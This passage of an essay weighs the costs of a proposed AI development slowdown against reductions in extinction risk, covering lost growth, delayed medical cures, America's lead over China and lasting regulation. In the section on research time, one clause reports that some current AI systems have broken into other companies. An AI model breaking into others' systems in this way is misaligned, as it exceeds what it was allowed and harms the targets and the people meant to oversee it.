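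Others thought no slowdown would happen. Before the July letter, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down. By mid-September, as Karpf noted, Musk and Altman had both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, though praising it did not commit them to slowing down.

Anthropic's 14 days are better evidence for the sceptics. Each company might prefer that they all wait, but each does best if it races while the others wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, and it explains why a company that recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone would adopt so much less alone. Cowen is probably right that voluntary restraint will be weak. But a prisoner's dilemma is the standard reason for a binding rule, so his pessimism about companies gives some support to Amodei's request for a law.

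### The price in lost income

Growth forecasts give a rough price for waiting. Suppose that AI would raise growth by a steady amount, and that a delay simply postpones the start of this boost. The economy then stays behind where it would have been by

lasting loss of income ≈ extra growth per year × length of the delay in years.

Cowen forecasts that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. If so, a one-year delay would leave income about 0.5% lower from then on. With GDP per person at $85,000, that is $425 per person a year, or about $145 billion a year for the United States. If AI instead raised growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would cost about 8% of income.

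To compare this with extinction, take Jones's value for a year of life, six years' consumption, and log utility. Losing 0.5% of income then costs each person 0.005 units of utility a year, while extinction costs six. The delay is worthwhile if

cut in extinction risk > lasting loss of income ÷ 6.

For a one-year delay on Cowen's forecast, 0.5% ÷ 6 is about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,200.

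| Extra growth from AI | Delay | Lasting loss of income | Loss per person per year at today's income | Cut in extinction risk that would repay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 60–90 days | about 0.1% | $70–$105 | 0.01–0.02 points |
| Half a point | One year | 0.5% | $425 | 0.08 points |
| Eight points | 60–90 days | 1.3–2% | $1,100–$1,700 | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Eight points | One year | about 8% | $6,800 | 1.3 points |

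As in Jones's first model, the population and the discount rate drop out of the calculation. But it assumes, among other things, that the boost to growth would last. If AI only raises income to a new plateau, an economy that starts a year late eventually catches up, so the loss is temporary.

The formula also does not account for future people being richer. Allowing for this makes the estimated loss from delay smaller. If *γ* is 2, and the discount and death rates are the ones in Jones's second model, a one-year delay needs to cut risk by only about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile on Cowen's forecast, and by about 0.2 points with growth of 10%.

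The smaller the risk from AI, the larger the share of it a delay must remove to be worthwhile. If the risk is one in ten, as Ord estimates, a one-year delay on Cowen's forecast makes up for the lost income if it removes 1/120 of the risk. If the risk is only 1%, as the record of past inventions suggests, the delay must remove about 1/12 of it. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, a one-year delay would not be worthwhile on the log-utility figures even if it made AI completely safe.

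So the people who expect the fastest growth, including Amodei, have the most to lose from a delay. His position makes sense only if he also thinks that the danger is large or that a little extra time would reduce it a lot. Cowen expects slower growth, so lost income gives him only a weak argument against a short delay.

### What a waiting period would hold up

The figures for 60 to 90 days are probably too high for a single wait under Amodei's plan, because the speed limit applies to using a new model for AI research. Customers could use the same model in the meantime, so a hospital or a law firm would lose nothing until the next model arrived late.

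The company could also keep working on that next model with its older ones. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A company that gave up all AI help for 90 days would therefore still make about 45 days' worth of progress. In general, if AI help makes research *k* times as fast, the progress lost is

length of the wait × (1 − 1/*k*).

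A 90-day wait loses 45 days when *k* is 2 and 81 days when *k* is 10. The limit would therefore matter most once AI was doing most of the research, the situation Amodei fears.

But the waits would add up. If a much stronger model came along every six months and each wait set the industry back 45 days, the industry would fall a year behind about every four years. Over time, Amodei's proposal would therefore set the industry back further, and give researchers more time, than a single delay of two or three months.

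Supporters of a slowdown can also reply that much of the growth will come from AI that already exists. Cowen's own explanation for slow growth supports this, since he thinks institutions will take decades to make good use of AI. If three quarters of his half a percentage point of growth came from the spread of existing models, a one-year halt to new ones would cost about 0.12% of income instead of 0.5%. Other industries would also use the engineers, electricity and capital that now go into AI. Yglesias made this point about a possible downturn in AI, writing that these resources "would not otherwise sit idle".

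The reply has limits. A firm could have said in mid-2024 that existing models were good enough, and a halt then would have left it without the far more capable models of 2026. The reply also does not work against forecasts of 10% growth, because those depend on AI that can run research and industry largely by itself, which no company has built yet.

### Patients who cannot wait

If AI leads to cures, people lose more by waiting in health and lives than in income. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He is asking for a slowdown even though he expects cures much sooner than Cowen does.

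About 62 million people die every year. If AI would eventually halve that number, and a one-year delay postponed the cures by a year, the delay would cause 31 million deaths, or nearly 0.4% of the world's population. To prevent more deaths than it caused, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. That is almost five times the reduction needed to offset the lost income on Cowen's forecast. On the same assumptions, a 90-day delay would cause nearly eight million deaths, close to the number of lives Gowers expected a 0.1% reduction in extinction risk to save.

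Most people who die are old, so counting years of life lowers the threshold. If a cure gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took forty from the average person, the threshold for a one-year delay would fall from 0.4 points to 0.1. The threshold would be higher if the cures also stopped ageing.

But a year's delay in AI might not delay cures by a year. If slow regulators are the bottleneck, as Cowen argues, promising drugs are already waiting in a queue, and a delay in AI would hold up few of them. He can't easily hold both that view and the view that a three-month wait for better AI would lead to millions of deaths. A delay would do much more harm if AI could also design faster trials or predict which drugs will fail, because it would then shorten the queue.

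### How long is the lead over China?

Cowen and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to keep export controls in place while the two governments discuss safety, and he seems to think the democracies can slow down a little without losing their lead.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as America could without falling behind.

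How many waiting periods America could take without losing its lead depends on how long that lead is. Suppose America is nine months ahead and China never slows down. If each waiting period sets America back 45 days, China would draw level after six of them. With a much stronger model every six months, that would take three years. That might be enough for Amodei, who thinks a year or two of extra time would help a great deal, but it is far too little for Lifland.

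The example assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, which is doubtful. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called *distillation*. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered this the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a slowdown in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The report gives some support to Mowshowitz's 2023 claim that China relied on imitation.

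In 2023 Cowen also saw no chance of international cooperation, which now looks a little too pessimistic. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after talks with Xi Jinping in November, Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A hotline is still much less than an agreement to limit training, which each side would have to verify.

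The danger of losing the lead to China could easily outweigh the lost income. Suppose a one-year delay raised China's chance of building the most powerful AI first by ten percentage points, and that this would be as bad as losing 5% of the value of the future. The expected loss is 10% × 5% = 0.5% of that value, as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. That is six times the income threshold on Cowen's forecast. Nobody has measured the 10% or the 5%, but Cowen seems right to stress China more than growth when he argues against slowing AI down.

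The second number, 5%, stands for how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one. But that number is lower if, as he warns, an unconstrained United States might become the bad guy itself.

### Rules that outlast the emergency

Cowen's October remark about overregulation suggests another cost, which is that the agency enforcing a delay may go on to regulate much else after the delay ends. If its rules lowered annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, income after forty years would be about 4% lower, eight times the loss that Cowen's forecast implies for a one-year delay. He would therefore find a waiting period with a fixed end date much easier to accept than a permanent agency with the power to block training.

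Governments sometimes loosen rules before they take full effect. The European Union delayed parts of its AI Act in July 2026, and some requirements for high-risk systems will now apply only from December 2027, according to EconoTimes. This counts against the idea that regulation only ever tightens, though one example from Europe can't show how an American agency would behave.

Restricting AI may also affect who controls it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which could have this effect because outside researchers can't study a model they can't use. Embedded evaluators would partly solve that problem, but they wouldn't reduce concentration and could increase it if only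 the biggest companies had them.

Some opponents would reject such rules almost regardless of the danger. The technology newsletter Stratechery, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), called a national or global regime to regulate intelligence deeply off-putting and preferred to "roll the dice", arguing that "surviving isn't everything" because living freely matters too. Cowen, who treats some rights as nearly absolute, may partly sympathize. But the argument is stronger against permanent surveillance of everyone's computers than against a 90-day limit on what a handful of companies do with their newest models. Extinction would also end everyone's freedom, so a person who values liberty still has to consider how likely it is.

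### What researchers would do with the time

These losses are justified only if the delay makes AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people very well. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

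Cowen could claim some credit for opposing a slowdown in 2023, since Amodei, one of the leading supporters of a slowdown, now agrees that it would have come too early. But Amodei's argument also means that Cowen can't just repeat his 2023 case, because the systems that researchers needed to study now exist, and some of them have broken into other companies.

Anthropic's six-week delay provides the first evidence of what a company might do with the time. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff moved to safety work. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times, but that count doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Fixing them also makes a model harder to steal or misuse, but doesn't ensure that the model has the right aims.

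It is also unclear how much of this required a delay. A company short of safety staff can hire more people, or move them from other work, while it continues training. On Cowen's forecast, a one-year delay would lose $145 billion of income a year, more than the $100 billion a year that Jones thought America could easily justify spending on safety. So spending more is probably the better policy if safety research mainly lacks money and people, but money can't substitute for a delay if researchers mainly need time to study each model before a stronger one replaces it.

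Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they build it. That is a fair criticism of models like Jones's, where a society can only accept or refuse a given risk, but it leaves open how much the odds would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help.

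On Cowen's forecast, the losses from a one-year delay, counting lost income, later cures and the invented figure for China, would be as bad as adding 0.7 to 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. To justify the delay, researchers would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least that much during the year. If the risk starts at 10%, they would have to remove up to a tenth of it, and Amodei hopes for much more than that from an extra year or two. If it starts at 1%, they would have to remove most or all of it, and Cowen would be right to refuse the delay.
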